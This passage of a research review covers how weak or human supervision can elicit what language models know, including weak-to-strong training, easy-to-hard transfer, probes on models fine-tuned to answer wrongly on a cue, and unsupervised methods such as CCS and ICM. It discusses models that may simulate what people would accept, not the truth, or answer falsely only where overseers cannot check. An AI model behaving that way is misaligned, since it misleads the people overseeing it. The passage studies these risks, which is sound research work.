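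Transfer was strongest between neighbouring difficulty groups and weakened as the gap in difficulty grew. Sometimes training made a model worse. Training on neither easy nor hard questions gave consistent gains across the whole range. The seven models tested, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, showed broadly the same pattern.

Human measures of difficulty were poor predictors of how hard questions were for the models. The strongest correlation was 0.56, between answer length and difficulty for the models in MATH. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with that difficulty in GSM8k, but only −0.08 in MATH.

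This may partly explain Hase and colleagues' success. If college questions are only slightly harder for a model than high-school ones, a model trained on the high-school questions needs to generalize only a little. The explanation can't be complete, because accuracy in their experiments fell as questions got harder, by nearly every measure of difficulty. But it suggests that a difference in difficulty that looks large to people can be small for the model.

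For this method, the right thing to study is how hard questions are for people, because trainers leave out questions that people can't label, regardless of how hard they are for models. The best case is questions that people can't answer but that are easy for the model, and training on easy questions should work well there. Kordi and colleagues' results are discouraging for questions that are hard for both. Their models had also already been trained to follow instructions, so there may have been less hidden ability left to bring out, and the researchers used only supervised fine-tuning, which has done poorly elsewhere.

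### Hard questions with known answers

These studies all used hard questions with known answers as stand-ins for questions that people cannot check. Hase and colleagues say that their results may not extend to questions that people cannot label reliably even with great effort, such as unsolved problems in science.

The test questions may also have been in the models' original training text, which Hase and colleagues had no way to rule out. If a model had memorised the answers, a little training might be enough to make it repeat them. That would still be a kind of elicitation, but it couldn't work on the target questions, because nobody has written down their answers. Hase and colleagues recommend using private test questions, or ones written after the model's training text was collected.

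Filan offered Hase two readings of the experiments. We may learn little from them about the real problem, because the models already knew how to do the hard tasks and we will want future systems to do things they don't yet know how to do. Or the results may be very good news, because models know far more than they show and need only a little steering. Hase replied that this depends on the use. He finds the results promising if we have reason to think a system is competent and want to direct that competence. If we want it to do something truly new, the better comparison is with older research on whether neural networks can combine familiar skills in unfamiliar ways, which they have often failed to do. In his slides, he makes a similar point in answer to the complaint that the training examples don't teach what the test requires. He aims to bring out what a model may know and doesn't claim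 to teach it anything new.

This defence of the experiments is fair, but it limits what they can support. Many of the questions people most want to ask would require a model to work something out rather than just recall it. Training on easy examples seems to recover less of the gap on tasks that require more reasoning, such as GSM8k and StrategyQA, though the intervals are too wide to be sure.

Filan also asked whether good behaviour would carry over as well as knowledge does. Training on text strongly encourages a model to learn biology but may give it less push to acquire human values, so results about exam questions might not apply to values. Hase agreed that the results could look worse for values. He wanted experiments in which researchers give a model incomplete feedback about what harms people and then check its behaviour carefully, which would also require known answers.

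The hard questions also can't distinguish an honest model from every kind of human simulator. A model trained on ten science questions for eight-year-olds did not answer college questions like an eight-year-old, so it was not imitating the least knowledgeable person who could have written the labels. But a model that gives the answers a well-informed examiner would accept gets full marks on ARC, MMLU and MATH, because researchers count the examiner's answers as correct.

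## Whether a model can do better than the faulty labels it is trained on

Labels on questions close to the target questions are likely to contain mistakes. A model trained on them can be more accurate than its labellers only if it agrees with the correct labels and departs from the wrong ones, but nothing in the training data marks which labels are wrong.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, set the pattern for experiments on this. Nobody can yet study people supervising a superhuman model, so they put a small model in the place of the people and a large one in the place of the superhuman model:

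1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the supervisor, on half of a dataset with correct labels.
2. The supervisor answered the questions in the other half. Its answers, mistakes included, became the weak labels.
3. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to get a ceiling.

They measured how much of the gap above the supervisor's accuracy was recovered. All the models were from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

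There were three kinds of task. The language tasks were yes-or-no questions from 22 datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. In the chess puzzles, the model had to give the best move. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chatbot answers a human rater had preferred.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Share recovered rises |
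| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when supervisor and student are close in size | Share recovered falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little improvement |

Students did better than their supervisors in nearly every pairing, which is encouraging because step 3 trains the student only to imitate. But a strong student should do more than outperform its supervisor. On chess, some large models trained on labels from much weaker models solved fewer puzzles than they did without fine-tuning, so the weak labels had kept them from using ability they already had.

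The weakest result is in reward modelling, the task closest to how companies train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human approval will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. But the "correct" labels in this task are themselves human preferences, so even a perfect score would only show that the student could predict what raters like.

### How much the students copied

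If a student agrees with its supervisor more often than the supervisor is right, it must be repeating some of the supervisor's mistakes, as when it agrees 80% of the time with a supervisor that is right 70% of the time. Burns and colleagues found agreement above the supervisor's accuracy in many of their student-supervisor pairings.

Copying also got worse during training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training examples. Stopping at the peak would have raised the share of the gap recovered on language questions by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. But finding the peak requires correct labels. When the researchers chose the stopping point by agreement with the weak labels, they got only about a third of that benefit.

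Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. This is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets. One explanation is that a small model's mistakes follow patterns that a large model does not represent and cannot easily learn from limited data.

### The confidence loss

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's own predictions, even where they contradict the labels:

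L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x)).

Here f(x) is the probability the student gives to "yes" on question x, f_w(x) is the supervisor's probability, and f̂(x) is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is lowest when the prediction matches the target. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

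The formula amounts to training on a blended label, (1 − α) f_w(x) + α f̂(x). Suppose the supervisor gives a probability of 0.8 to "the speaker is pleased", and the student gives 0.3, which rounds to 0. At the start of training the target is 0.8, so the student moves towards the supervisor's answer. If the student's probability still rounds to 0 when α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, and training pushes the student away from the supervisor's mistake.

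By the same arithmetic, the added term also preserves the student's mistakes, so it helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor, as one would expect when the student is much stronger. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the term raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

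The rounding also uses some outside information. The researchers set the cut-off so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes", because half of the answers in their datasets were "yes". This made a significant difference in only a few settings. However, the method is practical only when there are few possible answers, which excludes most of what people ask a chatbot.

Burns and colleagues also tried training through models of intermediate size. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels new data for the next, and so on up to the strongest model. This improved the results on chess, where training had worked well only when the two models were close in size. It helped little on language questions and not at all on reward modelling. Reward modelling improved when the student was first trained to predict the text of the conversations, without labels showing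 which answers the raters had preferred. This raised the share of the gap recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points. No method worked well on all three kinds of task, and Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept.

AI agents have since searched for better methods. According to The Decoder, the gains Anthropic's agents made, described earlier, disappeared in production, possibly because of overfitting. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against known answers many times, but they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of that process, so their results for the largest student are less likely to come from tuning.

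### What pretraining contributes

The usual explanation for these results is that the student already represents the right distinction, and weak labels only have to make it prominent. Burns and colleagues found some direct support for this: fine-tuning a model on partly wrong labels made the right answers easier to read from its activations. A linear probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the pretrained model's activations, and 78% after the model had been fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the full model on correct labels reached 82%.

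If the explanation is correct, a student with too little pretraining should fail. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using copies of two models saved at different points in pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Models with about a billion parameters supplied the weak labels, which concerned the helpfulness and harmlessness of chatbot answers. On helpfulness, roughly the first 15 copies of Pythia failed to beat their supervisor. Later copies succeeded, and then the improvement levelled off.

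A saved copy's performance also correlated strongly with how well a linear probe could read the right answers from it (R² was about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness). The students in this experiment were themselves linear classifiers on top of a frozen model, so the two numbers partly measure the same thing, and the correlation is less informative than it looks.

Yao and colleagues also proved a theorem about a much simpler learner. Each question is a list of d numbers, x, and the right answer depends only on how far x extends in one particular direction, v\*. The supervisor uses a somewhat wrong direction. The student starts with a direction w and adjusts it, one example at a time, to match the supervisor's answers. Pretraining is represented by the starting point, which is the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. In plain words, the theorem assumes that

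- unlabelled data vary clearly more in one direction than in the others, and this direction is close to v\*;
- the supervisor's mistakes pull the student off course only weakly, compared with the pull towards v\*;
- each training step is small;
- the function that turns the direction into an answer is smooth but too hard to learn from a random start.

Leaving out terms that vanish when d is large, the student's expected squared distance from v\* after T steps is then at most

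r^T · D₀ + (1 − r^T) · D∞, where D∞ = 7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ².

D₀ is the squared distance from v\* to the edge of a region around it in which the pull towards v\* is reliable. Because r is slightly less than 1, the bound moves from D₀ towards D∞ as training continues. In D∞, μ measures the strength of the pull towards v\*, and φ is an upper limit on the pull of the supervisor's mistakes. The term 7δG/μ comes from the randomness of training on single examples and shrinks with the step size δ. The other term in D∞ quadruples when φ doubles, and more training does not remove it. If the student starts from a random point instead, it makes no progress even with correct labels.

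This suggests why pretraining might be necessary, but it only partly explains how a student surpasses its supervisor. If the supervisor's direction lies outside the region, the student ends up closer to v\*. If it lies inside, the same assumptions put the supervisor within φ/μ of v\*. The limit D∞ is then at least twice the supervisor's squared distance, so the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement. Yao and colleagues also proved their result only for a small region, between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees around v\* in three examples, although in simulations it extended to about 50 degrees.

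Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, come closer to the idea of making a feature prominent. Their student is a two-layer network that has learned in pretraining which small set of s dimensions matters for a task, but not which direction within that set. It learns the direction from weak labels. The number of examples it needs grows roughly as s^(3/2) and does not depend on the full number of dimensions, d. With s = 100 and d = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the student needs about 1,000 examples, while a learner without the pretraining would need at least 10,000. The training also leaves the student's features for other tasks largely intact. But Awano and Suzuki can guarantee only that the student's error falls to about the weak model's own. Their theorem explains why weak labels can be enough to find a feature, but not why the student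 should end up with a better version of it than the supervisor had.

### Which mistakes get through

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a simple condition for a student to beat its supervisor. They assume squared error and a linear student, such as a linear classifier on top of a frozen model. Split the supervisor's error into a part the student can reproduce, with squared size C, and a part it cannot represent, with squared size U. In the basic case,

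supervisor's error = C + U,

student's error = C + A,

where A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student copies C in full and filters out U. It beats its supervisor exactly when U is greater than A, and ends up below it when the mistakes it filters out are smaller than the ones it adds.

Li and Cai give an example of two worlds in which the labels are equally accurate, with the supervisors' average error at 5, but the student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other. This happens, for instance, if A is 2 and the supervisor's error consists of a part of size 4 and a part of size 1. A student that can reproduce only the smaller part has an error of 2 + 1 = 3, and one that can reproduce only the larger part has an error of 2 + 4 = 6.

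Under this condition, a stronger student could do better or worse, because a student that can represent more has a smaller A but can also reproduce more of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues built an extreme case from science questions. Their student, a linear classifier that could represent everything its supervisor could, barely improved on the supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

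Fine-tuning a whole language model is not linear, so Li and Cai's equations do not apply to it exactly. The results of experiments on language models are still consistent with them. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with identical accuracy, some with random mistakes and others with mistakes on, for example, the longest questions. The gap recovered varied widely between the sets.

### Choosing which labels to trust

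Trainers can also try to remove wrong labels before training, most obviously by keeping only the labels on which the supervisor is most confident. Burns and colleagues found that this helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) do much better with a small network that uses the weak model's activations at the end of each answer to estimate the chance that the answer is right. They train this network on a dataset with known answers, apply it to a new dataset, and train the student only on the labels with the highest estimates.

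In one experiment, the researchers trained the network on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and used it to filter labels on five other sets of multiple-choice questions. The supervisor had 1 billion parameters and the student had 13 billion. The supervisor answered 43.1% of the questions correctly.

| How the researchers trained the student | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 73.8% |
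| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% |
| Weak labels on which two supervisors agreed | 76.7% |
| Weak labels that a public reward model scored highly | 78.4% |
| Weak labels that the trust network scored highly | 80.9% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% |

The student was 30 points ahead of its supervisor before any training, so beating the supervisor afterward is not evidence that the training worked. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure recovery from the untrained student, which gives 12% for random labels and 96% for filtered ones. Burns and colleagues measure it from the supervisor, which would give (74.7 − 43.1) / (81.2 − 43.1) = 83% for random labels. The trust network looks impressive on both measures, but plain weak supervision looks successful only when recovery is measured from the supervisor.

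On competition mathematics, a supervisor that solved about 4% of the test problems provided labels for a 4-billion-parameter student. Training on these labels raised the student's score from 10.9% to 19.6% without filtering and to 22.0% with it, while training on correct labels raised it to 22.9%. On chess, filtered labels sometimes worked better than correct ones. A 14-billion-parameter student solved 44.1% of puzzles after training on filtered labels and 39.9% after training on the official answers. Most of this advantage came from the choice of puzzles, because the student still solved 43.6% when it trained on the selected puzzles with their official answers. In another family of models, a student reached only 41.5% with filtered labels, compared with 54.5% with correct ones.

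Filtering also improved results in longer chains of models, where each newly trained model supervised the next larger one. With filtering, the 14-billion-parameter model at the end of the chain solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 39.1% for a similar chain without filtering.

The selected chess puzzles were easier than average, so filtering moves the training set away from the hard questions, just as dropping the labels people are unsure of does.

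Trainers must also decide how many labels to keep. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest checking a sample of the new labels against correct answers and using a standard bound. If a share m of the n sampled labels above some score is wrong, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share of wrong labels above that score is at most

m + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 500 checked labels, 3% of them wrong and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.03 + 0.055, or about 8.5%. In their own example they aimed for at most 10% wrong labels and kept 16.1% of the pool. (The bound holds for a score fixed in advance. Trying many and picking the best weakens it.)

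These methods all need some correct answers, either to train the network or to set the cut-off. The network worked on new questions in a familiar format, but did worse when the researchers moved it from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also takes the supervisor's activations as input, and nobody can get these from a human labeller. With people, trainers would have to rely on signals such as stated confidence, agreement between labellers, or a separate model that scores the written answer. The reward model in the table is the nearest equivalent, and it recovered 62% of the improvement that correct labels gave. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

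### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In the original experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of question it had trained on. People who supervise advanced AI may have to label questions unlike any they have learned from, and they may mislabel them, just as a radiologist used to one scanner may misread images from another.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, studied this question mainly with image classifiers. They trained a weak classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19 kinds, a stronger model trained on those labels was less accurate than the weak classifier.

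They then used photographs of wildlife from new camera locations, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from a different period. They also proposed a method of their own, RAVEN, which uses several supervisors. These are the accuracies, in per cent, with three supervisors for RAVEN:

| Images | Supervisor | Plain training | Confidence loss | RAVEN | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
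| Photographs, no shift | 54.9 | 66.8 | 68.3 | 67.9 | 74.5 |
| Wildlife | 43.8 | 46.8 | 48.0 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue slides | 66.9 | 67.8 | 68.9 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images | 26.2 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 29.5 | 59.7 |

Plain training recovered 61% of the gap when the images were familiar to the supervisor, and about 2% on average when they were unfamiliar. On satellite images the student did worse than its supervisor, and adding the confidence loss made it even worse. The student may already have learned from bad labels by the time the loss begins to count its own predictions, in which case the loss makes it more certain of the resulting mistakes.

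RAVEN first trains the student on the images that all the supervisors label identically. It then trains the student on a weighted average of their labels, adjusting the weights to favor supervisors whose labels fit the student's predictions. In most runs, the most accurate supervisor received the largest weight, although the method is not given the correct labels.

Jeon and colleagues report a 55% relative improvement over the best alternative on the image tasks. RAVEN recovered about 16% of the gap, compared with about 10% for equal weights. The results on text varied more. On product reviews from new reviewers, RAVEN recovered between half and nearly nine-tenths of the gap, depending on the models. In a medical test, a supervisor trained on Indian exams labelled questions from American ones. The supervisor scored 25.7%, and a medical model with 70 billion parameters trained on its labels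 scored 27.7%. With correct labels, the larger model would have scored 36.4%.

The supervisors in most of these experiments differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Jeon and colleagues doubt that this captures the variety among human experts. Human labellers may be more varied in some ways, but they also share misconceptions. Three English speakers with the same dictionary would all label the character at the broken window "pleased", and RAVEN would treat this as one of the easy examples it trains on first.

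### Labels that people write

Burns and colleagues warned that their results might be too optimistic about human supervision, partly because, as in the easy-to-hard experiments, the answers may have been in the training text. To test weak labels without this advantage, they had an old image classifier supervise a newer model that had learned only from unlabeled images. The classifier was 56.6% accurate. The newer model reached 64.2% when trained on the classifier's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so the weak labels gave 42% of the possible improvement. At least in image recognition, weak labels can therefore bring out knowledge that was never stated in a model's training data.

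Their other warning, that human mistakes may be easier to copy than a small model's, looks more serious. Pretraining gives a language model a lot of practice at predicting what people write, but not at predicting the mistakes of small models. The finding that larger students copied fewer errors might therefore reverse when the errors are human.

Burns and colleagues tried an extreme version of this. They added the supervisor's answer to every question, so that the student could simply copy it. With plain fine-tuning, the share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to an average of 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 80% to 4.6% and varied a great deal between tasks. Results with human labels should be better than this, because a real model would have to predict the human answer instead of copying it from the question. But the experiment shows that the best result in the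 original work depended on the supervisor's mistakes being hard to copy.

Predictable mistakes are therefore the main worry with human labels, since the earlier calculation showed that each one favours a human simulator. Hiring more labellers and taking a majority vote removes random mistakes but leaves the misconceptions that labellers share.

The natural next experiment is to replace the small model with people. Burns and colleagues suggested having children of about eight supervise the strongest available models on questions that adults can grade. The children's labels would include real human misconceptions, and the test would show whether methods such as the confidence loss still help when the student model has read a great deal of human writing.

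Trainers can't tell from unlabelled questions, however many they have, whether a student model is better than the supervisor whose labels it was trained on. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the questions, the supervisors' answers and the trained students are all identical, and only the correct answers differ. A student trained on one of the supervisors' labels is better than that supervisor in one world and worse in the other. Any procedure that uses no correct labels must misjudge which is better at least half the time in one of the two worlds. Trainers can find out with a limited number of correct labels, but these have to be for the kind of question at issue.

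## Whether answers can be read from a model's internals or drawn out without labels

Correct labels on checkable questions are equally consistent with an honest answerer and a human simulator. Researchers have tried two solutions. One is to read answers from the model's activations, which the impossibility theorem does not rule out because it concerns only feedback on behaviour. The other is to look for a set of answers that fit together, without using labels.

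### Probes trained on easy statements

Researchers usually train a linear probe on a model's activations at one layer, taken at the last word of each easy statement, and then run it on harder statements. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on statements that one number is larger than another and used it to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. In early trials, adding other kinds of easy statement made little difference.

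One way to get the weights is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. Suppose a layer has only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The weights are then (2, 0), and a cut-off halfway between the groups makes the constant *b* equal to −4. A hard statement with activations (2.8, 5) scores 2 × 2.8 − 4 = 1.6, which the formula given earlier turns into a probability of 0.83. Its second activation is far outside the range of the training examples, perhaps because the statement is long, but this doesn't affect the score because the second weight is 0.

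This assumes that the model represents truth along a single direction, which is the same for easy and hard statements. If hard true statements had a first number of only 1.5, the probe would give them a probability of 0.27 and classify them as false.

This approach also assumes that the probe detects whether a statement is true, rather than whether people would say it is true. Both properties separate the easy statements equally well. A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person by itself, which is an advantage over the reporter in the vault example. But a language model may already represent what people would say, and the probe can read that instead.

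### Models that make mistakes on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a probe trained on prompts that a model answers correctly still finds the right answer on prompts that the model answers incorrectly. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contains Bob. They wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. Five were on arithmetic, three on cities, and the others on authors, school science, product reviews and whether one sentence contradicts another. They fine-tuned each of eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each set, which gave 96 quirky models.

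Each set has a measure of difficulty and a rule for Bob's answers. These are four of them:

| Question | What makes it hard | When Bob says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is this city the capital of its region? | A small population | It is the region's largest city |
| Did this author write this book? | Few ratings on Goodreads | The author's first name is right |
| Is this review positive? | Ordinary models predict the answer badly | It contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words |
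| Is this sum correct? | The smaller number is large | The first digit is one too high |

The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts, then applied them to Bob's. The best of their seven methods used a probe that reads the activations for both possible answers to each question. It recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between a probe that had learned Bob's answers and one that had learned the correct answers from Alice's prompts.

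In a harder test, they trained the same kind of probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. People who supervise an advanced model may be in a similar position, since they can check only easy questions and the model may be truthful only on those. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, closing 75% of the gap between the baseline of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. The share ranged from 40% on school science to 92% on reviews, excluding datasets where the baseline and ceiling were too close for the measure to mean much.

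Probes worked best on middle layers. Early layers held little usable information. In late layers, the probes sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give rather than the correct one, presumably because the network was already preparing its output. On Alice's prompts these two answers are the same, so a probe trained there can fit the labels by tracking either one.

Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe's AUROC on questions like its training questions was at least 95% as far above 0.5 as the best layer's. If the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, they would use the earliest layer with an AUROC of at least 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88. This rule needs no labels from Bob's prompts, so people could use it when they can't check the target questions.

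The activations still contained the correct answers when the model answered as Bob. A probe trained on correct labels for Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. But truth did not obviously have a special status, since probes trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts also tended to keep following Bob's rule in Alice's prompts. The activations seem to have held both sets of answers, and the training labels determined which set a probe read.

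People can also use activations to flag suspect answers without finding better ones. The researchers fitted a normal distribution to the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs for each new question fell from it. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95 and required no examples of Bob's behaviour.

A model trained to make mistakes on cue may be an easy case, though. The fine-tuning taught each model the correct answers to the kind of question used in the test, and it involved only two characters. In the arithmetic sets, Bob accepts the correct result with its first digit raised by one, so a model probably has to work out the correct result to answer as Bob. People can misjudge the tone of a French sentence without first working out the right answer.

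The researchers also knew which prompts made the model truthful. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might always use a process that doesn't track the truth, but give false answers only to questions people can't check. A human simulator would be such a model. It would have no equivalent of Alice's prompts, and even on the easy training examples, its activations would come from working out what people would say.

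### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, trains a probe without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed it a year before Burns worked on OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments. Their idea was that truth is consistent in a way that few other features are, since a statement and its negation can't both be true. The method has four steps:

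1. Turn each question into a **contrast pair**, such as "Is the speaker annoyed? Yes" and "Is the speaker annoyed? No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the clearest difference within a pair would be its last word.
3. Fit a probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", so that the average loss over all pairs is as small as possible.
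4. Average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ to get the probability that the answer is yes.

The loss for one pair is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is zero when the probe is certain that one version is false.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
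| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the probability that the speaker is annoyed is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. The middle rows show why CCS needs both terms, since a probe could get a perfect score on either one alone without answering anything. In the last row the two probabilities are swapped, which leaves the loss the same but changes the probability that the speaker is annoyed to 0.15. CCS therefore finds a direction but doesn't determine which end of it is "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave more accurate answers, which uses a little information from the labels.

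Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. CCS therefore recovered (71.2 − 67.2) / (83.7 − 67.2) = 24% of the gap between the models' answers and the trained probes. In one model, putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of its answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed at about 83%. Putting correctly answered questions there had much the same effect, so the unfamiliar prompt may simply have disrupted the model's answers, even though the result looks like a model outputting one answer while representing another.

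Burns and colleagues acknowledged that CCS needs a direction that separates true inputs from false ones. The model must be able to evaluate whether a statement is true, and it must actually do so while processing the statement. It is unclear when both conditions hold.

Consistency also does little to distinguish truth from other properties, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Suppose a probe detects some yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a window. It gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the question does, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is zero, so the loss is zero, the same as for a perfect truth probe. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. The probe that training finds depends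 on what is prominent in the activations.

To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS's accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to chance, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt said what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes mostly learned her opinion. When the prompt described her views only in general terms, almost half the probes still learned her opinion of the texts those views applied to. Learning the opinion of someone in the prompt is close to the failure that critics of the method fear.

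The consistency loss may not account for most of CCS's accuracy. Burns and colleagues got 70.1% without it, using the direction along which the differences within contrast pairs vary most. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), CCS implicitly assumes that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most salient difference left is the one between true and false. The paper proposes sorting the activations into clusters and subtracting each cluster's average to reduce the influence of other prominent features.

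CCS did better on the quirky models in that it rarely followed the model's output. But on Bob's hard questions it recovered only 54% of the gap after training on Alice's easy questions. When Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, which is how people would use a method that needs no labels, it recovered 15%. It was also sensitive to wording: in one model, varying the style of the prompts reduced the share it recovered from 67% to about zero, while the best method trained with labels fell only from 87% to 83%.

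### Searching for labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximisation, or ICM, searches for a set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label a set of questions so that the labels are logically consistent and each label is easy to predict from the others. They then fine-tune the model on these labels. The score they try to maximise is

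U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label, and P is the probability the model gives to that label when the other labelled examples are in its prompt. The weight α is usually between 20 and 50.

Take four statements from the paper:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
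- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The two statements in each pair can't both be true. Labelling the four statements false, true, false, true avoids that contradiction, and a model that has seen three of the labels can predict the fourth because they all fit one concept of harmlessness. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9, then with α = 50 the score is 50 × 4 × ln 0.9, or about −21. Labelling the statements true, false, false, true also avoids contradiction, but those labels fit no single concept. If the model gives each of them a probability of 0.4, the score is about −183.

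Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give about eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, compare the consistent ways of labelling both examples and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the overall score. If it lowers the score, keep it only sometimes, and less and less often as the search goes on.

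The last step stops the search from getting stuck with a poor set of early labels. With the paper's settings, the search keeps a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time at the start and about 2% of the time after 1,000 steps. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

These are the main results, in per cent, for Llama 3 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters:

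| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (one person's labels) |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | Not reported | 79.7 | 80.5 (correct labels) |

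The blog task is the most relevant to questions people can't answer, because the correct answers are on record but people are bad at guessing them. Five annotators guessed correctly about 60% of the time, and prompting the model with their labels did not bring out its full ability. ICM scored within a point of the result with correct labels.

The helpfulness result is easier to overrate because the test treats the majority vote of four people as the "correct" answer. A human simulator would therefore also do well on it, as it would in OpenAI's reward-modelling experiments.

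Wen and colleagues then used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on those labels, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They compared it with an assistant that learned from a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. A third reward model gave the two assistants similar scores on average, with the unsupervised one ahead on chat and safety and behind on mathematics and code. The human labels therefore added little to the average score, though that score doesn't directly measure whether the assistants' answers were true.

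ICM can find only concepts that are already salient to the model. The researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance, since nothing connects the sun with the quality of a poem. According to Anthropic's summary, the method also doesn't work with long inputs, because it has to fit many examples into one prompt.

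### A cheaper method that does about as well

In 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, took ICM apart to see which of its components mattered. The two most useful were feeding the model's own predictions back to it as examples and removing contradictions. They combined these in a simpler procedure:

1. Ask the model to label some questions without any examples.
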